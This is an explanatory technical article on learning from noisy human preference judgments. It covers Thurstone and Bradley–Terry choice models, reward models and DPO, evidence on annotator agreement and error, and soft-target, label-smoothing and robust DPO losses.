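# Learning from noisy human preference judgments with calibrated uncertainty

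## What does it mean to treat a human choice as noisy evidence?

Preference learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that infers what people want from the choices they make. Its data are preference judgments, each of which records one person's choice between two or more options. Psychologists have used such judgments since the 1920s to measure qualities that have no natural unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. Developers of language models now use them to train chatbots to give answers that people like. Because one person may choose differently on different days, and different people disagree, many methods treat a choice as noisy evidence about a preference.

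Suppose ten people read the same question and the same two answers, A and B, and seven of them choose A. A developer could record this as "A is better", which is a clear instruction for training but discards the three dissenting votes. Recording "people choose A 70% of the time" keeps the dissent but assumes that these ten people represent everyone exactly. A more careful record would say that the share of all similar people who would choose A is probably between about 40% and 90%. The range is wide because ten votes are few. A fair coin lands heads seven or more times in ten tosses about 17% of the time, so the votes do not establish that most people prefer A.

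### Random choice models

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone began with the observation that one person can judge the same pair of objects differently on different occasions. He concluded that the impression an object makes must fluctuate. He assumed that each object's impressions are normally distributed, with their own spread, around a most common impression, which sets the object's place on a scale. The observer reports whichever object made the stronger impression at that moment. Verdicts are therefore split when two objects are close together on the scale and become nearly unanimous as the distance grows, so the proportion favoring one object measures the distance between them.

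Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive number $w$, its worth, and sets the probability that a person chooses $i$ over $j$ at $w_i/(w_i+w_j)$. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) traces the interest in comparing pairs to sensory testing, where people judge tastes and smells more easily a few samples at a time. Ernst Zermelo had already proposed the formula for chess tournaments in the late 1920s, and Ford rediscovered it in 1957.

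In one of Bradley's examples, the model estimates a preference that a tally of votes could not. Tasters compared four variations of a product in 372 paired trials, but nobody compared the third with the fourth. The fitted worths were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, so the model predicts that tasters would choose the third over the fourth about 62% of the time. The model also smooths the rates for pairs that tasters did compare. They chose the second variation over the first in 80% of 140 trials, and the fitted rate is 83%. A test of fit gave Bradley no reason to doubt the model for these data.

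In 1959, R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from his Choice Axiom, under which the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. Any set of choice probabilities that obeys the axiom can be written in terms of worths, and with only two options this gives the Bradley–Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen such derivations, from maximum entropy to playground games.

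Yellott (1977) points out in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that Thurstone's and Luce's models make nearly the same predictions for pairs, although the models look unrelated. Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time, and B over C 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that they choose A over C 84.5% of the time. The simplest version of Thurstone's model, in which all impressions have the same spread, predicts 85.3%, a difference that would take a great many votes to detect.

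Economists took up the same ideas. Daniel McFadden, writing in Access Magazine, recalled using them to forecast ridership on San Francisco's BART rail system before it opened. The official forecast was about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team predicted 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden added that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons. It had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to a station and how many would use the bus, which shows that a forecast can get the overall share right while being wrong about individual choices.

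### From random errors to the Bradley–Terry formula

The Bradley–Terry formula follows from Thurstone's picture with one change to the errors. Write A's score as $s_A$ and the impression it makes on a given occasion as $s_A+\varepsilon_A$, where $\varepsilon_A$ is a random error, and do the same for B. The person chooses A when

$$s_A+\varepsilon_A > s_B+\varepsilon_B.$$

Now let the two errors be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. If A's impression happens to equal $x$, then B's falls below it with probability $\exp(-e^{s_B-x})$. Averaging over every value that A's impression could take gives

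$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{s_A-x}\,\exp(-e^{s_A-x})\,\exp(-e^{s_B-x})\,dx.$$

The substitution $t=e^{-x}$ turns this into an elementary integral:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{s_A}\,e^{-(e^{s_A}+e^{s_B})t}\,dt=\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}}=\sigma(s_A-s_B),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Bradley and Terry's worths are simply $w=e^{s}$.

Inverting the formula converts a choice rate into a score difference. The odds of choosing A are $e^{s_A-s_B}$, so a 70% rate means a difference of $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85, and an even split means a difference of zero. The range of 40% to 90% in the opening example corresponds to score differences from about −0.4 to about 2.2, which includes zero.

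Hamilton and colleagues report one rationale from psychology for assuming Gumbel errors. An impression that averages many small stimuli has normal errors, while one that reflects only the strongest stimulus typically has Gumbel errors. This explanation is plausible, but it is not an established finding about people, and paired choices cannot confirm it. Yellott proved that other error distributions produce exactly the same formula for pairs, and that the Gumbel becomes the only candidate once people also choose among three options.

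The unit of the score matters more in practice. The model measures score differences relative to the size of the errors, so it cannot distinguish a weak preference from careless judging. If a second group of people had the same preference between A and B but made errors half as large, their fitted score difference would be 1.69 instead of 0.85, and they would choose A about 84% of the time.

### Reward models, policies and DPO

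A reward model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to outputs such as text. Developers often start from a trained language model and add a layer that produces one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. The network can score answers that nobody has judged, which a list of fitted worths cannot do. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood: they look for the network weights that make the recorded choices most probable. That amounts to minimising the average, over all recorded pairs, of

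$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. For the ten votes on A and B, with score difference $d$, the log-likelihood is $7\log\sigma(d)+3\log\sigma(-d)$. Its slope is $7-10\,\sigma(d)$, which reaches zero exactly when the model predicts 70%. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every answer's score for a prompt changes nothing.

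A policy is the model that produces the outputs. For a language model, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, then adjust the policy so that its answers get high scores. They subtract from the score a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for differing from a reference policy, which is usually the model before this stage.

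Direct preference optimization (DPO) does the job in one step. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. For a given reward $r$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

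The last term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. What remains is the reward-model loss, with the policy's own log-probabilities in place of the scores:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)]\big),\qquad \ell(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Here $\ell(y)$ measures how far training has raised or lowered the log-probability of answer $y$.

The penalty for drifting survives, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, because the reference policy is still in the formula.

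A policy can fit a 70% choice rate for answer A perfectly and still produce A far more than 70% of the time, because how often it produces A also depends on $\beta$ and the reference policy. The score difference of 0.85 equals $\beta$ times the change, from the reference policy to the trained one, in the log-odds of producing A instead of B. If the reference policy is equally likely to produce either answer, the trained policy would favour A by 7 to 3 with $\beta=1$ and by about 4,800 to 1 with $\beta=0.1$.

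### Hard and soft targets

A hard target is a training label that names one option as the right answer, whether it comes from one person's choice or from a majority vote. A soft target gives each option a probability, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines its soft labels as estimates of the true preference probability, which a developer can get by averaging several people's votes. (The paper's own experiments used labels simulated by a language model.) With a soft target $p$ for A, the most direct extension of the loss is

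$$-\,p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d),$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(d)=p$.

A majority vote turns the seven-to-three split into "A is right", and the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(d)$. This loss has no minimum at any finite score, because it keeps falling as $d$ grows and the predicted probability approaches 100%. In a real network, factors such as limited training time and the need to fit thousands of other pairs with the same weights limit the score, but this pair's label does not.

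Hard targets preserve the disagreement if a developer keeps all ten votes as separate targets. The ten losses then add up to exactly ten times the soft-target loss at $p=0.7$, so both have their minimum at the same score. Taking the majority vote discards the three votes for B. Collecting only one vote per pair also leaves no record of disagreement about that pair, but a network may still learn a sensible rate by pooling votes from similar pairs, some of which went the other way.

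What a soft target leaves out is the number of people behind it. Seven votes in ten and 700 in 1,000 both become 70%.

### Choice noise and uncertainty about the preference

Choice noise is the variation that would remain even if the learner knew the preference exactly. Machine-learning researchers usually call it aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is the learner's uncertainty about the preference itself, which more data can reduce. If a thousand people compare two answers and split evenly, the next person's choice is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but the learner knows the underlying rate to within about three percentage points.

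*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, gives the standard decomposition. If the next choice is coded as 1 for A and 0 for B, its variance equals the average variance at a known rate (choice noise) plus the variance of the rate itself (uncertainty about the preference). The table shows this decomposition for a learner who starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the votes to get a posterior.

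| Votes for A | 95% range for the underlying rate | Choice noise | Uncertainty about the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2.5% to 97.5% | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 7 of 10 | 39% to 89% | 0.205 | 0.017 |
| 700 of 1,000 | 67% to 73% | 0.210 | 0.0002 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 47% to 53% | 0.250 | 0.0002 |

More votes shrink the last column towards zero but don't reduce the choice noise, which comes from the people themselves. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A developer can address ignorance by buying more judgments, or keep a policy away from answers whose scores are poorly known. More judgments of the same kind would help very little if a thousand people have already split evenly.

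An ordinary reward model outputs one score per answer and therefore one probability per pair. A prediction of 50% could mean that people split evenly or that the training data contained nothing like this pair, and a developer can't tell which from the prediction alone. *RewardUQ* spells out the usual assumptions that each answer's score is a fixed number and that all the noise in people's choices comes from the final random draw between the two answers. Some researchers let the score vary randomly too, which moves the predicted probabilities towards 50%.

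Noise can also come from differences between people as well as from one person's inconsistency. Thurstone derived the law for one observer who judges each pair many times. To apply it to a group whose members each judge once, he had to assume that impressions vary across people as they do within one person, which seemed safe "if the group is not split in some curious way". Seven people who would always choose A and three who would always choose B can produce the same count as ten people who each choose A 70% of the time. A new person's choice is uncertain in both cases, but only members of the second group might change their answers if asked again.

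Bradley and Terry found such a split in 1952, in a small trial of roast pork from pigs on three diets. Two judges made 15 comparisons each. Of the ten that included the first diet's pork, one judge chose it once and the other chose it seven times. When the judges' choices are pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 times out of 20, which looks like near-indifference. Bradley attributed most of the variation in the results to the disagreement between the judges.

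## How noisy are human preference judgments, and does the usual model of error fit them?

Two people who compare the same pair of AI-written answers typically agree about 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if both chose at random. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 independently judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa rescales agreement so that chance scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. It was 0.43 overall, 0.50 for law and regulation, and 0.35 for the arts.

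The paper treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling on how well any model could predict these labels, which is probably too low. Suppose each expert picks the more popular report with probability $p$. Two experts agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which equals 0.714 when $p$ is about 0.83. A model that always named the more popular report would then match a single expert 83% of the time. The ceiling is lower than 83% if some pairs are harder than others, but it can't fall below 71.4%.

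Many disagreements are about whether two responses differ in quality. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house annotators with members of the public on 209 pairs, and let both groups answer "same quality". The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group preferred a response while the other answered "same quality".

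Narrower questions seem to produce more agreement. For *IndoPref* (2025), two groups of native Indonesian speakers rated answers on relevance and fluency. Their scores on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, were 0.97 and 0.86. But high agreement does not prove accuracy. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time on 300 samples, while language models acting as annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, perhaps because they share the same errors.

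Researchers less often ask the same person to judge the same pair twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected judgments from people who compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Some of the other 24 may not be reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same". If we ignore that option, a person who picks their favourite 80% of the time on each occasion would repeat a choice 68% of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that people are not much more consistent with themselves than the report experts were with one another.

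Ratings fluctuate too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two datasets for cases where one person had scored nearly the same thing twice on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, they found three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. The two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of 281 cases. These figures may overstate the noise in paired choices, since people often find it easier to compare two things than to use a scale consistently.

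### Random and systematic errors

An error is random if it is unrelated to the content of the answers and to how the annotator sees them. Slips of attention are mostly random. Near-ties also produce random variation, since a small fluctuation in the annotator's impression is enough to change the choice. Fatigue adds slips, but it also causes systematic error if tired annotators start choosing whichever answer is longer or comes first. Similarly, an annotator who lacks the expertise to follow a proof may guess at random or may systematically favour the more confident prose.

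Unclear instructions are harder to classify. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each may apply their own reading consistently, so asking them again would not reveal the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues also review decades of behavioural research in which wording and presentation order changed people's answers. A preference for the first answer shown or for longer answers is systematic because it pushes many annotators in the same direction.

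Collecting more votes removes only the random part. Suppose people have no preference between A and B, but 60% of them choose whichever answer they see first, and everyone sees A first. After ten votes, A's share will typically land within about 15 percentage points of 60%. After 1,000 votes it will land within about 1.5 points of 60%, although the right answer is 50%. In general, the mean squared error of the measured rate after $n$ independent votes is

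$$b^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n},$$

where $p$ is the rate at which people choose A and $b$ is how far bias has moved that rate. Only the last term shrinks. A developer can cancel position bias by showing half the annotators the answers in reverse order. No such trick works for length, which belongs to the answer itself.

Li (2026) proves in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* how quickly independent errors cancel in panels of AI judges. If 100 judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the best weighted vote is wrong less than once in 10,000 cases. A judge that is right only 30% of the time is equally useful, because the weighting reverses its vote. But a developer needs examples with known answers to find out which votes to reverse, and human preference data rarely includes them.

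Carelessness can also look random in one person's answers and still bias the average. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Part of this gap could be a ceiling effect, since a careless rating can hardly be too high when a request deserves a score near 100. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the filtered verdicts make better training data.

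### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so it predicts the same error rate for a pair of poems and a pair of proofs if their score differences are equal, regardless of who is judging or how long the texts are.

The model also requires choices to be transitive on average, in a demanding sense. Write $p_{AB}$ for the probability that a person chooses A over B. If $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least one half, then

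$$p_{AC}\ge \max(p_{AB},\,p_{BC}).$$

This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if people choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, they must choose A over C at least 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts 78%.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) reviews strong evidence that people choose more consistently when the options are further apart, whether they are judging brightness, favourite colours or gambles. This supports a model in which the probability of choosing the higher-scoring option rises with the score difference, but it doesn't establish that the curve is logistic, or that it is the same for every person and every kind of item.

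Slips of attention break the formula at the extremes. If a person intends to choose A with probability $p$ and the recorded choice is the reverse of the intended one with probability $\varepsilon$, the flip rate, then the record shows A with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p).$$

With a flip rate of 10%, no answer can win more than 90% of the time, however good it is. The Bradley–Terry model has no such limit, so it interprets the missing 10% as a sign that the preference is moderate. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let $\varepsilon$ vary from pair to pair with features such as the length of the answers. That is a reasonable modelling assumption, but it is not a measurement of where people slip. (Training losses that correct for flips come in the next section.)

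Transitivity can fail even if every choice follows a sensible ranking. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) describes a mixture model in which a person draws a ranking at random each time and chooses by it. Suppose the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB are equally likely. The person then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives all three options the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Lasting differences between groups of people can produce the same pattern.

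*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested strong stochastic transitivity on language models' choices, including choices between moral dilemmas, and rejected it for every combination of model and dataset it tried. This is a reason for caution when language models act as judges, but it is not evidence about people. Preferences can also violate the condition without being cyclical. In the general version of Thurstone's model, people's impressions of some options vary more than their impressions of others. People might almost always choose A over B, but choose A over a more variable option C only slightly more than half the time, even if C is the worst of the three on average.

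The evidence on people is mixed so far. Bradley's tasting data passed a test of fit, but the example of the two pork judges in the previous section showed that pooling choices can hide disagreement.

### Response times and stated confidence

People tend to choose quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when the options are close. Psychologists often describe this with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up as a random walk with a steady drift. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets the drift equal to the score difference $d$. The person chooses A if the total evidence reaches $\tfrac12$ before $-\tfrac12$, and B otherwise. The probability of choosing A is then exactly $\sigma(d)$, the Bradley–Terry formula.

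The model also predicts how long the choice takes. The walk drifts at rate $d$, so its average end point equals $d$ times the average time $T$. The average end point is also $\tfrac12\sigma(d)-\tfrac12(1-\sigma(d))=\sigma(d)-\tfrac12$, and therefore

$$d=\frac{\sigma(d)-\tfrac12}{T}.$$

Dividing the excess choice rate by the average time gives the score difference directly. The table compares these predictions with those of a Bradley–Terry model that allows for slips.

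| Score difference | Choice rate for A | Choice rate with a 10% flip rate | Average decision time, relative to a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 66% | 0.94 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 86.2% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 89.8% | 0.33 |

Doubling the score difference from 3 to 6 barely changes the choice rate, but it cuts the decision time almost in half. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise found that response times add information when preferences are strong. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on choices ranked by speed, and the model matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. But those response times were simulated. Real ones also depend on reading speed and answer length, so the method compares times only within groups, such as one annotator's choices.

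Response times can even show which option a person prefers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues start from the fact that choices alone reveal nothing about preferences without some assumption about the errors. Suppose A seems better than B by 1 point on 70% of occasions, and worse by 4 points on the other 30%. The person chooses A 70% of the time, but values B half a point more on average. If we fitted a model with symmetric errors, we would wrongly infer that the person prefers A.

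Speed can give the skew away, because the rare choices of B come from large differences and should be fast. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove a condition that rules out such cases. Let $F_A(t)$ be the share of A choices that the person makes within time $t$, and $F_B(t)$ the same for B. If the person chooses A with probability $p>\tfrac12$, and

$$F_B(t)\le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_A(t)\quad\text{for every } t,$$

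then A's average value is at least as high as B's. The proof still assumes that larger differences produce faster choices, but it needs no assumption about the shape of the errors.

Stated confidence is easier to collect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 74% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with 75 comparisons it could be due to chance. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026) built confidence into the error model. Thirteen people compared vibrations from a game controller and rated how sure they were from 1 to 5. For a score difference of 1, the model predicts that a person will choose the better vibration about 54% of the time at confidence 1, 72% at confidence 3, and nearly always at confidence 5. The researchers set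 these noise levels using pilot studies and simulations, so the study shows that such a model is usable but doesn't establish that the levels are right.

Low confidence could mean that the two options are nearly equal or that the person is judging carelessly, and choices alone can't show which.

### Why strength of preference depends on the error rate

Recall that Bradley–Terry scores measure preferences only relative to the size of the errors. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are how much a person values two answers, and $k$ measures how reliably they choose, the choice probability is

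$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\sigma\big(k\,(u_A-u_B)\big).$$

A reward model can recover only the product $k(u_A-u_B)$, so it infers strength of preference from the error rate.

This only changes the unit of the scores if $k$ is the same everywhere, but it distorts the results if $k$ varies. Suppose lawyers judging legal answers choose the correct one over the incorrect one 95% of the time, while people without medical training judging medical answers do so 60% of the time. The fitted score differences are 2.94 and 0.41. A model trained on both would give correctness about one-seventh as much weight in medicine as in law, even if everyone cared more about medicine. RLHF would then reward the policy less for getting medical answers right than for getting legal answers right.

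Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the strength of a preference also matters when a system has to take risks. Suppose a person's true scores are 1 for a good outcome, 0 for a mediocre one and −10 for a catastrophe, and the person judges gambles by their average score. They would give up the mediocre outcome for a chance of the good one only if the risk of catastrophe was below 9%. Now suppose 5% of the recorded choices are flipped. In the recorded data, the good outcome beats the mediocre one 71% of the time, and the mediocre one beats the catastrophe 95% of the time. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to those two rates differ by 0.89 and 2.94, and a system that used them would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 23%.

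### How much damage does a wrong error model do?

Most research on this question comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's actions in a task rather than from paired choices. Its usual model of behaviour, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its long-run value. With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

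Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and inferred their rewards twice, once with the right model of the bias and once with the Boltzmann model. Wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model harmed the inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a person walks towards a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. Under the Boltzmann model, this choice implies that the two rewards are similar in size.

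Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found both a reason for alarm and a reason for optimism. They proved that in tasks with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof relies on a contrived person, whose odd behaviour occurs at exactly the actions in the dataset. Under a stricter assumption, the error stays in proportion:

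$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le \frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

where $\theta^*$ holds the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, and $D$ measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the real ones (their KL divergence). The assumption is that the log-probability of each action curves downward as the reward parameters change, by at least an amount set by $c$. It rules out an action that becomes less attractive as a reward grows and then becomes attractive again.

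Experiments supported the optimistic result. In simulated mazes and a lunar-landing game, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. The inferred reward improved steadily as the assumed model moved closer to these players' behaviour.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic, partly because they measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the distance between reward parameters, so two tiny rewards with opposite signs count as close even though they rank every policy in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate use a distance that is zero only when two rewards rank all policies identically. They prove that, by this measure, no continuous model of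 behaviour is safe against small disturbances, because very different rewards can produce almost the same behaviour. For example, choosing one option over another 50.1% of the time is almost impossible to distinguish from choosing it 49.9% of the time, but the two rates imply opposite preferences.

They also prove that assuming a slightly wrong discount rate, which sets how much a person values later rewards, can lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. This matters less when someone compares two finished answers than when someone acts over many steps. The Boltzmann model does tolerate any error in its temperature, the counterpart of $k$, because changing the temperature multiplies all rewards by the same number. But this holds only if a single $k$ applies to all the data, which isn't true of the lawyers and the medical answers, where $k$ differs between topics.

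These results make it unsafe to assume that a roughly correct error model gives a roughly correct reward. They don't show that the worst case is common, and the landing-game experiment suggests that better models of people help.

### What uncertain decisions reveal

People's decisions can reveal more about their preferences when they are uncertain about the facts. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an official who decides whether to quarantine travellers. If a perfect test shows who is infected, every official makes the same decisions, and an observer learns nothing about how they weigh public health against freedom of movement. If the official has only symptoms to go on, the decisions reveal how the official weighs the two.

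Let $c$ be the cost of quarantining a healthy person and $1-c$ the cost of releasing an infected one. The official minimises the expected cost by quarantining anyone whose probability of infection is at least $c$. An official who does so from 10% upwards therefore treats a missed infection as nine times as bad as a needless quarantine. To estimate $c$ to within $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to observe

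$$m\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ describes how densely the cases cluster around the threshold. If infection probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, 74 decisions are enough to estimate $c$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to about 740. If every case is clear-cut, no number of decisions is enough.

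The result extends to some kinds of human error. If the official ignores part of the evidence and the observer knows which part, the same formula holds. If the observer doesn't know, the number of decisions needed grows with $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon$. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows the probability of infection in each case, and that the official minimises expected cost, which real people often don't do.

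The official is uncertain about the facts, not about their own preferences, but a similar rule holds for choice noise. In the Bradley–Terry model, one vote carries $p(1-p)$ of information about a score difference, where $p$ is the choice rate. This is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.01 for a 99% favourite, so measuring the favourite's lead with the same precision takes about 25 times as many votes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only 291 clear preferences for training and testing its model. Such labels are probably more repeatable, but dropping the close calls discards much of the evidence about how strong people's preferences are.

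## How do soft targets and noise-corrected losses change training?

A model trained on preference judgments learns to predict the choice rate that minimizes its loss. Developers who expect noisy choices can shift that rate by changing the labels or by accounting for mistakes in the loss. The formulas for these adjustments look similar, but some move the model closer to people's real preferences and others move it further away.

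### What a hard target does

When A is labeled the winner, the loss $-\log\sigma(d)$ keeps falling as $d$, A's score minus B's score, grows. The loss is 0.69 at $d = 0$, 0.13 at $d = 2$ and 0.007 at $d = 5$.

In DPO, an unlimited gap means that the policy stops producing B. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this happens whatever the value of $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. A few votes can cause this. If people choose A 80% of the time, three votes will all go to A about half the time, making it look as if people always choose A. RLHF with a separate reward model may have less of this problem in practice, because developers regularise the reward model and its scores stay finite.

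Training on many separate votes has the same best fit as training on the soft target they average to. Majority voting changes that fit because it exaggerates how often the more popular answer is chosen. If people choose that answer 70% of the time across many similar pairs, the majority of three annotators will favour it 78% of the time, and the majority of nine 90% of the time. A developer who collects more votes per pair but keeps only the majority's choice therefore moves the model further from the true rate.

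When each pair has only one label, a network with enough capacity can also memorise that label and make predictions as if people were unanimous about every pair. Single labels are also noisier. If 70% of people prefer one response, a single label has a variance of 0.21, while the mean of ten has a variance of 0.021. But ten votes cost the same whether a developer collects them on one pair or on ten, and ten pairs give the network more varied examples.

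### Soft targets and label smoothing

Since $-\log\sigma(-d)=-\log\sigma(d)+d$, the loss for a soft target $p$ simplifies to

$$-\log\sigma(d)+(1-p)\,d.$$

This is the hard-target loss plus a penalty of $1-p$ per unit of gap. With a 70% target, the penalty is 0.3 per unit, and the gap stops growing when the model predicts 70%. With a 100% target, the penalty is zero, so the gap can grow without limit.

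Label smoothing applies the same charge to every pair. The developer picks a smoothing rate $s$ and turns each recorded win into a target of $1-s$ for the winner and $s$ for the loser. Eric Mitchell proposed this for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO. If $d$ is now the recorded winner's score minus the loser's, the loss is

$$-(1-s)\log\sigma(d)-s\log\sigma(-d).$$

Even a unanimous pair now has a finite best gap, $\ln\frac{1-s}{s}$. With $s=0.1$, the gap is 2.2 and the prediction is 90%.

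That prevents runaway gaps, but it doesn't correct for mistaken labels. Suppose people prefer A 90% of the time and a fifth of the recorded choices are reversed at random. The record will show A winning at a rate of

$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74.$$

Plain DPO converges to 74%, while conservative DPO with a smoothing rate of 0.2 converges to $0.8\times0.74+0.2\times0.26=0.644$, or 64.4%. Setting the smoothing rate equal to the flip rate applies the flips a second time.

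### Robust DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, designed a loss that undoes the flips instead. Let $L_A=-\log\sigma(s_A-s_B)$ and $L_B=-\log\sigma(s_B-s_A)$ be the ordinary losses for a vote for A and a vote for B. We want replacement losses $R_A$ and $R_B$ that equal the ordinary ones on average after a share $\varepsilon$ of votes has flipped:

$$(1-\varepsilon)R_A+\varepsilon R_B=L_A,\qquad (1-\varepsilon)R_B+\varepsilon R_A=L_B.$$

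Solving the two equations gives robust DPO:

$$R_A=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L_A-\varepsilon L_B}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The minus sign distinguishes robust DPO from conservative DPO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) labels the conservative formula, which has a plus sign, as robust DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the correct formula for robust DPO. The sign is worth checking before comparing results across papers.

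In a noise-corrected loss with a flip rate of 0.2, a recorded vote for A acts as a target of 133% for A and −33% for B. If 74% of the recorded votes are for A, the average target for A is $0.74\times1.333-0.26\times0.333=0.90$, which is the share of votes A would get without flips.

Correcting for flipped votes increases variance. In this example, a developer needs about six times as many flipped votes as clean ones to estimate the rate with the same precision. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, Chowdhury and colleagues derive an error bound in which the number of votes needed grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. This factor is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20% and 25 at 40%, and at 50% the labels contain no information.

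Robust DPO also makes memorisation more dangerous. For a single recorded vote, its loss equals the ordinary loss minus $\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,d$. As the gap $d$ grows, the ordinary loss flattens out, but the robust loss keeps falling towards minus infinity. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that each flipped label pushes the policy harder in the wrong direction, and rely on the correct labels to outnumber the flipped ones.

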